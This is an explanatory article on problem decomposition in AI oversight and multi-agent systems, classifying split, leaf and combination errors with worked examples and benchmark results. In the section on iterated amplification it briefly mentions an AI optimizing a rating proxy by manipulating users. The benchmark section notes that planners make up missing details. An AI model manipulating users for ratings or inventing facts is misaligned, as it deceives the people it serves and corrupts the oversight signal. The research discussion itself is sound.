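# Faulty Splits and Faulty Answers: Two Sources of Error in Problem Decomposition

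## What does it mean to split a problem, and where can the error enter?

Problem decomposition means breaking a hard question into smaller ones, answering each separately, and combining the answers. People do this when they draw up a budget or divide a research project among colleagues, and programmers have long written software this way. Since about 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, have also studied it as a way for people to supervise work that nobody could judge as a whole. The method can fail because someone answers a smaller question wrongly, or because someone chose the wrong smaller questions, in which case the result may be wrong even if every answer is right.

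A household budget can illustrate both sources of error. Suppose somebody wants to know how much a household spent last year. The household paid 12,000 for rent, 6,000 for food, 2,400 for transport and 1,600 for insurance, a total of 22,000, but no one person has seen all the bills.

### The procedure

The procedure is recursive, which means that each small question gets the same treatment as the large one.

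1. A worker, who may be a person or a copy of an AI model, receives a question.
2. If the question is easy enough, the worker answers it and reports the answer to whoever asked.
3. If it is not, the worker writes down some subquestions, and a rule for turning their answers into an answer to the question in hand.
4. The worker passes each subquestion to a fresh worker, who sees that subquestion and nothing else, and who begins again at step 1.
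5. When the answers come back, the worker applies the rule and reports the result upward.

A split consists of subquestions and a rule for combining their answers. In the household case, the worker at the top asks for the year's rent, food, transport and insurance costs, and the rule is to add them. The rule is part of the split because multiplying four correct figures would give the wrong total. The worker who receives the food question may find that no single record covers it and split it again into groceries and meals out. The questions then form a decomposition tree, whose root is the original question and whose leaves are the questions that workers answer directly. The food question and everything beneath it form a subtree.

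The splitter chooses the subquestions and the rule, the answerer answers a leaf, and the combiner puts the answers together. One worker often does several of these jobs, but it helps to distinguish them.

### Where the idea comes from

An AI system learns from a signal of how well it is doing, and often a person supplies that signal, for instance by labelling a picture. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where no person can supply it. Its example is the design of a public transit system. One person can neither produce a good design nor take in enough information to judge somebody else's, and waiting to see how the system turns out takes years. In such cases, developers tend to use a substitute that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users report being. An AI that optimizes hard for the substitute may learn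 to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The hope behind decomposition is that a person who cannot judge the whole can still judge the pieces. The research organisation Ought named this idea factored cognition and explained it with a thought experiment. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the reader has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, but may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. If each copy also has 100 copies, there are 10,000 assistants two levels down, all working on small pieces without needing to know what the whole is for. Ought wanted to find out which problems could be solved this way, and it later ran experiments with real participants. It was partly interested in supervision, and in a tutorial of the same title it contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems that they supervise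 only by the final result. The tutorial treats factored cognition as a precondition for the step-by-step kind.

Christiano and colleagues turned the picture into a training method called iterated amplification. A person takes a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, gives it to a copy of the AI agent and reads the reply. After a fixed number of rounds, the person writes a final answer. The agent then learns to produce such answers directly, without the intermediate steps. At first its replies are random, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the agent learns to answer those, the person can delegate them and take on slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the agent comes to approximate what an enormous team of copies of that person would have said.

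They tried this on five toy problems. One was to follow a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, through many repetitions. The question of where an item lands after 2k reshufflings splits into where it lands after k and where that position lands after another k. The agent learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one that trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of the splits for each task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-coded algorithm supplied the splits. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, which is most of what matters for supervision.

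Their argument for optimism is that the splits need not be especially good. In the transit example, a person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then split usefulness into routes, capacity and waiting times, and cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. If the answers help at all, the person with helpers does better than the agent alone, and the agent has something to learn from. A budget that leaves out insurance is still closer to the truth than a guess. But in this scheme only the person's own choices define a good answer, so if the person never asks about a consideration and no copy raises it, the agent has no obvious way to learn it.

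*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification, factored cognition and recursive summarisation (summarising parts of a text, then summarising the summaries) as methods that rely on decomposition, and notes that AI supervision methods in general ultimately depend on human judgement, which can fail. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing schemes assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but in hard research experts will disagree about some pieces. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, though the same paper describes how far this holds for safety research as an open question.

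### Language models that split questions

Problem decomposition began as a proposal about people and imagined assistants, and is now a common way to build software around language models, the AI systems that read and write text. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had one model do every step. For a question such as whether two bands had the same number of members, the model wrote a list of subquestions. It then answered each one in a separate context, with neither the original question nor the other subquestions included. If a subquestion depended on an earlier answer, the model rewrote it to include that answer. In the last step, called recomposition, the model answered the original question using the subquestions and their answers.

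Across four sets of questions, the split method got 81.8% right, against 86.0% when the same model reasoned step by step in one pass. But the split method was less affected by misleading cues in the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. These lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the single pass, because a model that answers a subquestion without seeing the cue cannot follow it. The researchers also had to adjust their instructions because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own.

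Systems differ in how much information they give each worker. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, studied search systems in which a main agent (a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools) writes the subquestions and each sub-agent receives only one of them. A third model, which is not given the others' reasoning, writes the final answer from the subquestions and the sub-agents' reports. This is almost exactly the procedure above, with splitter, answerer and combiner as separate programs. In *GRASP* (2026), each sub-agent also receives the original question and the earlier answers.

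Commercial products work similarly. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a sub-agent that starts without the earlier conversation, works from a message summarising its task and sends back a summary. Anthropic tells developers to include in this message any file location or earlier decision the sub-agent will need, because it is the "only channel from parent to subagent". Most sub-agents also load the project's standing instructions, however, and a variant called a fork inherits the whole conversation. Since June 2026, sub-agents in Claude Code have been able to launch their own sub-agents, with a limit of five levels, according to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* release notes.

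The largest example so far comes from mathematics. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They told a lead agent to split the work among the other 999, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. Unlike the isolated workers in Ought's thought experiment, these agents shared a database of tasks and notes. An earlier version of the project used a platform that linked every statement to the smaller statements beneath it, which is essentially a decomposition tree. Martin and colleagues report that before they adopted the platform, their agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

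Splitting a problem does not always help. Cai and colleagues found that separating the roles raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points over a single agent, depending on the size of the model. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), which draws on several business deployments, reports that one agent with a library of instructions frequently beat a design with sub-agents on quality, and often cost less. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent searching for several facts fills its context with passages that matter to only one of them, and sub-agents keep those passages separate, whereas a customer-service agent may have few such passages to separate.

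### Three places where the error can enter

Back in the household, the true total is 22,000 and there are three ways to miss it.

| What happened | Rent | Food | Transport | Insurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 22,000 |
| Leaf error | 12,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 21,000 |
| Split error | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 | no question | 20,400 |
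| Combination error | 1,000 a month | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 11,000 |

A leaf error is a wrong answer to a leaf question. For example, the worker on food missed some receipts and reported 5,000, while everyone else did their job correctly.

A split error is a fault in the subquestions or in the combining rule, so that correct answers to the subquestions can still produce a wrong result. For example, if the splitter divides a household's spending into three questions and leaves out the 1,600 spent on insurance, the total will be 1,600 too low even if the three workers answer their questions correctly and the combiner adds the answers correctly.

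A combination error happens when the split is sound and the subanswers are true but the combiner puts them together wrongly. Suppose the splitter asks for the monthly rent and the yearly cost of everything else, with the rule that the combiner should multiply the rent by twelve before adding. The combiner skips the multiplication, adds one month's rent to a year of other costs, and gets half the true total. If the splitter's rule had been to add the figures as given, the same wrong total would count as a split error, because the combiner would have followed the rule.

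All of this turns on what makes a split sound, and the definition fits in a line. Write a(q) for the true answer to a question q. A split of q into subquestions q₁, …, qₙ with combining rule r is sound if

r(a(q₁), …, a(qₙ)) = a(q).

So whether a split is sound depends on what would happen if every answer were true, whatever answers the workers actually give. A sound split can still produce a wrong total, as it did with the 5,000 for food. If the splitter forgets insurance and the worker on food overstates its cost by 1,600, the split is unsound but the total is still the correct 22,000, and that figure alone would not reveal either mistake. The definition is clearest when a question has one true answer. In choosing between two transit designs, the combining rule has to weigh cost against usefulness, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a given split is sound.

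The distinction matters because a check that catches one kind of error can miss the other. A reviewer who checks every answer against the household's bank statements will find the 5,000 at once. But if the splitter forgot insurance, the reviewer will confirm the rent, food and transport and sign off on 20,400, since there is no fourth answer to check. The total won't reveal the omission either, because 21,000 and 20,400 are both plausible for a household like this one. To catch it, somebody has to compare the list of subquestions with the original question and notice what is missing, which takes some knowledge of what households spend money on.

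The workers are badly placed to notice a gap in the split. The person who looks up the rent sees only a reasonable question about rent. Isolating each piece makes it small enough to judge, but it also hides the full list, where the gap would show. The splitter and anyone who reviews the splitter's work are therefore responsible for the gap. Some pipelines include such a review. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for questions that need several facts, has an inspector that examines the subquestion as well as the documents found for it. If the subquestion is badly worded, the inspector sends it back for rewriting, and if the documents fall short, it orders a wider search. But the inspector looks at subquestions that a planner has already written, and an omission like the insurance is a fault in the list as a whole.

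## In what ways can a split be faulty?

A faulty split can give the right answer by luck. If the household in the budget example has no insurance, a splitter who forgets to ask about it will still get the right total, because the forgotten item is zero. The same three questions would give the wrong total for a household with insurance. The test from the previous section therefore has to cover more than the case at hand to judge the split itself.

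### Sound by luck and sound in every case

Let S be the set of situations that the splitter cannot rule out when choosing the subquestions, and write a(q, s) for the true answer to question q in situation s. A split with combining rule r is sound in every case if

r(a(q₁, s), …, a(qₙ, s)) = a(q, s) for every s in S.

A split is sound only by luck if the equation holds in the actual situation but fails in some other situation in S. Which situations belong in S depends on what the splitter knows. For example, someone who has read the letter cancelling the household's insurance can safely leave out the insurance question, but someone who knows nothing about the household can't.

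This version of the test also shows when a better rule could fix a split. Suppose two households have identical rent, food and transport costs, but only one also paid for insurance. The three subquestions have the same answers in both households, so any rule that uses only those answers gives both the same total, which must be wrong for at least one of them. In general, if two possible situations have the same subanswers but different answers to the original question, no rule will work and the splitter has to change the subquestions. If there is no such pair, some rule gives the right answer every time, and the splitter only has to find it.

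A sound split can still be useless. For example, a splitter could pass the original question down unchanged and have the combiner repeat whatever answer comes back. A good split also needs subquestions that are easier to answer than the original, and preferably no more of them than necessary.

### Missing cases

Mathematicians often prove a statement about all numbers by dividing the numbers into cases, and the split is faulty if it leaves a number out. Suppose someone wants to show that |x| ≥ x for every real number x, where |x| is x without its sign, and splits the problem into x above zero and x below zero. If x is above zero, |x| equals x. If x is below zero, |x| is positive and x is negative, so |x| is larger. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers zero. The statement is also true for zero, since |0| = 0, but the two proofs don't establish that. If the statement is |x| > 0 instead,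 the proofs of the two cases are again correct, but the conclusion is false for x = 0.

*Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) makes completeness one of three requirements for a planner, here a language model that divides a user's request among specialised agents. Completeness means that the subtasks together include all the necessary information in the request. This requirement catches some omissions more easily than others. If a user asks for a hotel near the station for under 100 euros and no subtask mentions the price, anybody who compares the request with the subtasks will see the gap. But the same comparison would not reveal the gap in the budget example, because the question never mentions insurance.

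### Misread questions and wrong rules

A splitter can also ask about the wrong thing. Suppose the question is who was prime minister when the author of *Emma* was born, and the splitter misreads it as asking about the novel's publication. It then asks when *Emma* came out and who was prime minister at that time. The correct answers lead to Lord Liverpool, but Jane Austen was born in 1775, when Lord North was prime minister. Nothing below the split looks wrong, because the subquestions are clear and fit together well, but they belong to a different question.

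Sometimes the subquestions are right but the rule for combining their answers is wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,209 test cases for the plans that AI agents write, describes a user who wants to buy the toy cars in a photograph for three nephews. Each nephew should get the same number, and the user will buy extra cars if necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a plan that counts the cars and works out how many extra ones the user needs, but then calculates the price from the original count. If the photograph shows four cars, the plan correctly finds that the user needs two more, then gives the price of four. This is a split error because the mistake is in the plan itself.

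### True answers that leave the question open

A split can interpret a question correctly and cover every part of it, yet still not settle the answer. Suppose somebody asks which of two hospitals had the higher survival rate last year. The splitter asks for each hospital's survival rates among mild and severe cases, with the rule that a hospital that does better in both groups has the higher rate overall.

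| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 95 of 100 survived (95%) | 630 of 900 survived (70%) | 725 of 1,000 survived (72.5%) |
| Hospital B | 810 of 900 survived (90%) | 60 of 100 survived (60%) | 870 of 1,000 survived (87%) |

The two groups cover every patient. Hospital A does better in both, so the rule picks A, but B has the higher overall rate because most of its patients had mild illnesses. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The splitter should also have asked how many patients each hospital had in each group, so that the combiner could work out a weighted average. The original rule would have given the right answer if the two hospitals had treated the same mix of patients, so somebody who tried the split on a few similar hospitals might well conclude that it works. The split would also be reasonable for a different question, such as which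 hospital treats its patients better.

### Subquestions that depend on each other or on missing context

To find out who was prime minister when Jane Austen was born, you first have to find the year of her birth. If the splitter sends out both subquestions at once, the second worker receives a question about an unspecified year. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chains, where each subtask uses the previous result, from branching structures, where some subtasks can run side by side. It also distinguishes methods that fix all the subtasks in advance from methods that choose each subtask after seeing the last result. Choosing subtasks one at a time avoids the unspecified year, because the splitter can put 1775 into the next question.

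The right structure for a split depends on the task. Liu and colleagues ran a chain version and a branching version of the same method with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On competition mathematics problems, the chain scored 52.1 and the branching version 48.0. On writing a story around the answers to ten trivia questions, the chain scored 54.3 and the branching version 63.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics suits step-by-step reasoning, while writing suits work in parallel. This seems plausible, since the steps of a calculation usually depend on each other and the ten trivia questions don't.

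When a part depends on context it lacks, the fault is harder to see from the top level of the split. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, a language model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of similar length. It favoured paragraph breaks but did not consider what the passages were about. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

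In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. Although the summary is false, it makes more sense to blame the split than to call this a leaf error, because a careful person with the same few hundred words might have made the same mistake, and the obvious fix is to provide more of the chapter. The human raters would probably not have caught it either, since they were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, and the summary was reasonable given that text. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the book itself, but the models of the time could read too little text at once, and the change would have complicated the software.

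Wu and colleagues expected passages to lose context, and they supplied part of it by giving the model its own summaries of earlier passages along with each new one. This helped more than giving it the earlier text in full, because the model didn't have room for enough of that text. But earlier summaries can't help with a detail in a mystery novel that turns out to matter 200 pages later, because its importance isn't apparent when the early passage is summarised. Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor to include in a summary of its own passage. The theme is prominent in the book as a whole but absent from all the summaries. Extra background for each passage would not obviously solve this, because no subquestion is about the theme.

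People who had read the books gave over 5% of the summaries by Wu and colleagues' best model a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5. On average the summaries were still much worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events. They also changed significantly when only the random choice of where to cut the text changed, so their contents depended partly on where one passage ended and the next began. Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. That drop includes errors in summarizing passages and combining summaries as well as context lost in the cutting, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

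Current models can read a whole novel without having it cut into 450-word passages, but splitting a long text can still reduce errors, even when the split loses some context. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates the losses from dependence between the pieces of text, from the model that reads each piece, and from merging the partial results. These correspond closely to split, leaf and combination errors. The loss from the reading model can grow faster than the length of the text. Suppose a model makes 4 mistakes on one chapter and 16 on two chapters read together. Reading the two chapters separately gives 8 mistakes, so the split is worthwhile as long as the lost context and the merging add fewer than 8 more.

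### Subquestions that nobody can answer

The test of soundness uses the true answer to each subquestion, even if no one can find it. If the household has thrown away its food receipts, the question of what it spent on food still has a true answer, and a split that includes that question is still sound, though it won't produce a total.

Li and colleagues require solvability, which means that at least one agent can fully answer each subtask without help. For example, a user asks how much tin to add to 100 kg of copper to lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. A planner might first ask a search agent for the melting points of tin and copper, then ask another agent to calculate the amount. According to Li and colleagues, the search agent may not handle a query about two metals at once, so the planner should ask about each metal separately. A person with a chemistry handbook could easily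 answer the combined question. This is a borderline kind of split error because whether the subquestion is bad depends on who receives it. When a planner gives a hard question to a weak agent, the failure could as easily be attributed to the agent. The planner usually has to guess what an agent can answer, since it has only a short description of each one. Testing 5 subtasks on 10 agents would take 50 trial runs, so Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict how well an agent would do.

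Asking about the metals separately makes each question answerable, but it doesn't settle how much tin to add. Copper melts at 1,085 °C and tin at 232 °C. An agent that assumes the melting point falls in a straight line as the share of tin rises will decide that the mixture should be one-third tin, which means adding about 50 kg. Mixtures of copper and tin don't follow a straight line, so the two melting points aren't enough to answer the question, much like the survival rates of the two hospitals. The planner needs to ask for the melting points of the mixtures.

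Sometimes no split will work because the task requires information that nobody has. Sun and colleagues built 400 unsolvable tasks and counted how often each of 12 models correctly refused to produce a plan. Refusal rates ranged from 60% to 80% when a task contained openly contradictory conditions, but from 6% to 65% when it depended on something the model had no way of knowing. One such task was to send an email to an address that the user had mentioned in a phone call that morning. When models failed to refuse these tasks, they typically made up the missing detail or used a placeholder. The resulting plan looks complete because no step is missing, only a detail within one.

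### Surplus subquestions

Li and colleagues' third requirement is that a split should contain no irrelevant or duplicate questions. A surplus question doesn't make a split unsound if the combining rule ignores the answer. For example, a split might include one question about a household's total insurance spending and another about its car insurance. The rule can discard the second figure, but if it adds the two together, the total counts the car insurance twice. Li and colleagues make an exception for spare agents in case one fails, which is a sensible precaution against leaf errors.

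Every extra question takes computation. Liu and colleagues compared methods that plan and answer within a single call to the model with methods that call it separately for each subtask. On one writing task, a method with separate calls used ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the single-call method that used the most. A branching version used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. These figures are for splitting in general, but an unnecessary question uses as many tokens as a useful one.

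It is less clear how much surplus material harms the result. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten irrelevant tools, such as extra databases or search functions, to the list available to the planner. The share of whole plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 79.3% to 67.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weaker models' scores changed much less, and two improved slightly. However, any plan that used an irrelevant tool was graded as wrong. In a task about an invasive species of clownfish, GPT-5 queried the right database with and without the extra tools. When it had them, it also called one that resolves species names, and its score fell from 1 to 0. Some of the decline therefore comes from plans that would probably have worked but included an unnecessary step.

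### How often planners make these mistakes

Sun and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the plans by type, which gives some idea of how common each fault is. In the main test, the 12 models each wrote a complete plan for each of 1,109 tasks before taking any action. The tasks averaged about twelve steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the plans, using a known good plan for each task as a reference, and could record several errors in the same plan. The error categories overlap with the faults above but don't match them exactly.

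| Error in the benchmark | Closest fault in a split | Lowest rate among the 12 models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Misread question | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Incomplete coverage | Missing case | 2.9% | 47.9% |
| Broken constraint | Missing case or misread question | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| Logic error | Wrong rule or ignored dependence | 6.3% | 45.1% |
| Misused tool | Subquestion sent to something that can't answer it | 2.3% | 25.6% |
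| Invented tool or fact | Partly ignored dependence, partly no equivalent | 2.7% | 32.8% |

The models rarely misunderstood what the user wanted, with a rate of 3.1% or less for 11 of the 12. Most models left out a required part of the question far more often. GPT-5 did so in 2.9% of its plans, and the older GPT-4o in 33.5%. The most common error in 11 of the 12 models was breaking a constraint, meaning a condition set by the user or by the system's instructions. Many of these errors are probably omissions too, since a plan that omits the price limit on a hotel leaves out part of the question.

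The figures for incomplete coverage probably understate how often a planner would forget something like the insurance, because many of the tasks list their own parts. One, about false positives in scientific journals, has six numbered steps. Another spells out what a restaurant bill should include, such as the service charge, the sales tax and a division among three people. A model can cover these parts by working through the request. It is harder to think of a part that nobody has mentioned, and GPT-5's 2.9% is weak evidence of how well it does that. The benchmark also doesn't test for lost context of the *Pride and Prejudice* kind, since one model sees the whole task and writes the whole plan.

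Task length affected some models more than others. GPT-4o's plans were correct for 36% of tasks with up to five steps and 4% of those with more than twenty, while GPT-5's were correct for 78% and 75%. Models also did worse when they had to plan everything in advance. On 300 matched tasks, they wrote a correct complete plan 42% of the time, but chose a correct next step 76% of the time when they could see the results so far. Part of this gap arises because a complete plan has more steps to get wrong. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them, so these rates are a better guide to which faults are common than to how often the best current systems make them.

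The rates also depend on the judge. When given a reference plan for comparison, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human reviewers about whether a plan was correct in 92.2% of 720 cases. A question can have many sound splits, so a judge also needs to accept correct plans that differ from the reference. Gemini agreed with the reviewers in 92.6% of the 54 cases with such plans. Without the reference plans, its agreement over all 720 cases fell to 80.8%.

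## Why does a bad split near the top spoil everything beneath it?

The damage from a planning mistake depends largely on where in the tree it happens. If a worker at the bottom misreads a receipt, one figure is wrong, but if the splitter at the top writes the wrong subquestion, every worker beneath it takes that subquestion as given. They may divide it sensibly and answer and combine the parts correctly, yet still produce a true answer to a question that doesn't help answer the root question.

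### The earl's grandmother

Cai and colleagues give an example from their search system, in which each sub-agent sees only one subquestion. The system was asked to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. In one run, a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the question. It asked for Hugh's father, learned that he was Alexander Montgomerie, and then asked for Alexander's mother. The system gave the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie.

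In another run, the searching sub-agent stayed the same but the splitter was Qwen3-1.7B, a model roughly 167 times smaller. The small splitter wrongly turned "paternal grandmother" into a question about Hugh's mother. The sub-agent correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The splitter then generated a question about Anne's parents, and the system's final answer was Helenor Hay, apparently the earl's maternal grandmother. Every search in this run returned accurate evidence.

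The sub-agent couldn't have detected the error, because nothing in a question about Hugh's mother indicates that the original question was about his father's mother. A better sub-agent would have returned Anne Livingstone with more evidence, and a vote among five sub-agents would have returned her too. A worker should usually take its question as given. When Cai and colleagues used a searcher that had learned to plan for itself, it tended to re-plan the narrow subquestions it received and search too much.

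Two other parts of the system had enough information to catch the mistake. The splitter received Anne's name before it wrote its next subquestion. The model that wrote the final answer received the original question along with the subquestions and reports, so it could have noticed that the system had never looked up the earl's father. But that model couldn't order another search, and none of its reports mentioned Alexander's mother. Unless it had learned about the family in training, the best it could have done was decline to answer.

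### What one mistake wastes

In a tree where every question splits in two for three rounds, the root splits into two subquestions, those split into four, and those into eight leaves. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 splits and 8 leaf answers. The table shows how much work one wrong question wastes, depending on its position in the tree.

| What is wrong | Splits wasted beneath it | Leaf answers wasted |
|---|---|---|
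| One leaf | 0 | 1 |
| One subquestion from a second-round split | 1 | 2 |
| One subquestion from the first split | 3 | 4 |
| Both subquestions from the first split | 6 | 8 |

When each question splits into two, a wrong subquestion at the first split wastes half the tree, however deep the tree goes. With d rounds of splitting, it wastes 2ᵈ⁻¹ leaf answers and 2ᵈ⁻¹ − 1 splits. For ten rounds, that is 512 answers and 511 splits, while a wrong leaf wastes one answer. Wider splits limit the damage. If the root splits into ten subquestions, a mistake in one of them wastes about a tenth of the work.

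These counts measure lost work, not the chance of a wrong result. If the root needs every leaf, one wrong leaf makes the result just as wrong as a bad first split does. But fixing the leaf takes much less work, because it only requires asking that one question again and redoing the combining above it. Fixing a bad first split means discarding all three splits and all four leaf answers.

Mistakes near the top also do more harm when the answer is a quantity, because they give every answer beneath them the same fault. Suppose four workers look up four parts of a household's spending, and each makes a small slip. Some will report too much and others too little, so the slips partly cancel in the total. But if the subquestion above them named the wrong year, all four will look up that year's spending. If prices were lower then, all four figures will probably be too low, so their errors will add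 up in the total.

### The ceiling on better answers

To see how far good answering can compensate for uncertain splitting, suppose the first split in the same eight-leaf tree is sound with probability 0.8 and the lower splits are always sound. Workers answer each leaf correctly with probability 0.9, independently, and the root is right only if the first split is sound and all eight leaves are right. All eight leaves are right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the root is right with probability 0.8 × 0.43, or about 34%.

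If five workers answer each leaf and we take the majority view, the majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. All eight leaves are then right about 93% of the time, and the root 75%. This is a big improvement, but no further work on the leaves can get the root past 80%, because in the other 20% of cases the workers are answering questions that don't lead to the answer.

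| | First split sound 80% of the time | 95% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaf right 90% of the time | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Each leaf right 99.1% of the time | 75% | 89% | 93% |
| Every leaf right | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The top row shows that fixing the split first is not always best. With leaves at 90%, improving the first split from 80% to 95% raises the root only from 34% to 41%, and even a perfect split gets it only to 43%. Raising each leaf from 90% to 92.5% would do as much as the perfect split. This is because the root depends on eight leaves and only one uncertain split, so a small gain per leaf is compounded eight times. Once the leaves are at 99.1%, better splitting helps more. It can add 14 points, from 75% to 89%, while perfect leaves would add only 5.

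The calculation overstates the benefit of voting because it treats the five workers as independent. Five copies of one model often make the same mistake, and then the wrong answer wins the vote. The calculation also slightly overstates the harm of unsound splits, since an unsound split can still give the right answer by luck. The first split matters more here only because the calculation assumes that no other split can fail. If each of the seven splits were independently sound 95% of the time, all seven would be sound only about 70% of the time, and a fault in the bottom row would spoil the root as surely as one at the top.

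Another assumption is that the root needs all eight answers, which isn't true of every question. Suppose eight people each search one room for a set of keys. Only the person in the right room has to search well. If the list of rooms includes the right one with probability 0.8, and a searcher in the right room finds the keys with probability 0.9, the search succeeds 72% of the time. Better searching can raise that only to 80%, the same ceiling as before, because nobody will find the keys if their room isn't on the list. Here, though, most of the remaining failures come from the split.

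Systems differ in which component limits their performance. *Multi$^2$* (2026) describes an agent for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, in which one component, the planner, writes sub-goals and another carries them out. Bad sub-goals caused only 2 of 54 failures on tasks like those in training, and 4 of 68 on less familiar ones, so it made sense to keep the planner fixed and continue training the other component, as the researchers did. Household tasks probably divide in familiar ways, so the planner had few chances to make mistakes. In the search system of Cai and colleagues, by contrast, a larger splitter helped much more than a larger sub-agent.

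### How errors build up along a chain

The calculation treats each answer as right or wrong. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which an answer can be nearly right and improve gradually. In this setup, a language model reasons in a chain, repeatedly posing a subquestion, answering it, and adjusting its current belief until it decides to stop.

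Write y for the true answer, mₖ for the belief after step k, and eₖ = mₖ − y for the error. At each step the model gathers some evidence, which consists of a pull toward the truth plus random noise:

evidence = α(y − mₖ₋₁) + ε

It then moves its belief by a fraction γ of that evidence. Subtracting y from both sides gives the rule for the error:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

The last sign is a plus when calculated by hand, but this makes no difference because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative.

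- eₖ₋₁ is the error left over from the previous step.
- α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well the subquestion is aimed at what is still wrong. At 1 it is aimed perfectly, at 0 it is irrelevant, and below 0 it is misleading.
- γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the model shifts its belief in response to new evidence.
- ε is the noise in answering, such as a slip or an invented fact. It averages out to zero.

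When γ = 0.5, a well-aimed subquestion with α = 0.8 multiplies the old error by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An irrelevant one leaves the error unchanged, and a misleading one with α = −0.4 multiplies it by 1.2. Noise in answering adds the same amount of error however large the old error was.

The two kinds of mistake therefore behave differently over several steps. Five well-aimed subquestions with no noise reduce an error of 10 to about 0.8. If one of the five is misleading, the final error doubles to about 1.6. An answering mistake that adds 1 to the error at the first step shrinks to about 0.13 by the fifth, because four well-aimed steps follow it. As long as every subquestion is well aimed, the accumulated noise levels off, for these values at about 0.6 times the typical size of ε. The error grows by 20% at each step without limit if every subquestion is misleading.

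Jin and colleagues' formula doesn't support their further conclusion that the error must first fall and then rise as the chain gets longer. In the case they work out in full, where γ and α stay constant, the error moves steadily toward a fixed level. The difference between multiplying the old error and adding to it doesn't depend on that conclusion.

### What the chain leaves out

In the chain, the factors multiply, so the position of a misleading subquestion doesn't matter. One misleading step out of five doubles the final error whether it comes first or last. In the tree, a wrong subquestion wastes four leaf answers at the first split and one at the last, so the chain can't explain why the top matters more.

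More fundamentally, a chain can begin to undo the damage from a misleading step because every subquestion responds to the current error and the evidence depends on the true answer y. In a tree, the evidence for workers under a wrong subquestion depends on that subquestion's own true answer, y′, so it leads them toward y′ instead of y.

Suppose the true answer is 10, the wrong subquestion has the answer 16, and the workers start from a belief of 0. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and no noise, their belief moves to 6.4, 10.2, 12.5, 13.9 and 14.8, approaching 16. The second step lands near the true answer, and each later step moves further from it, even though the workers reason well throughout. If their reasoning were noisy, reducing the noise would only make them end up at 16 more reliably.

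The formula also uses a single running belief. In a tree, the two halves beneath the first split normally have separate beliefs, so progress in one half can't correct a mistake in the other. The halves are combined only at the root.

### Which mistakes turned up in practice

Jin and colleagues also classified actual failures. They gave language models short transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice games and blackjack with altered rules, and asked the models to work out the rules. One hidden chess rule let a piece move in a straight line and then shift one square diagonally. Two people independently labelled each failed attempt by three models that reason step by step before answering. Each range below gives the lowest and highest figures among the three models.

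| Game | Failures labelled | Bad subquestions | Answering errors | Stopping too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 4–6% | 87–95% | 1–7% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 9–14% | 79–87% | 4–8% |
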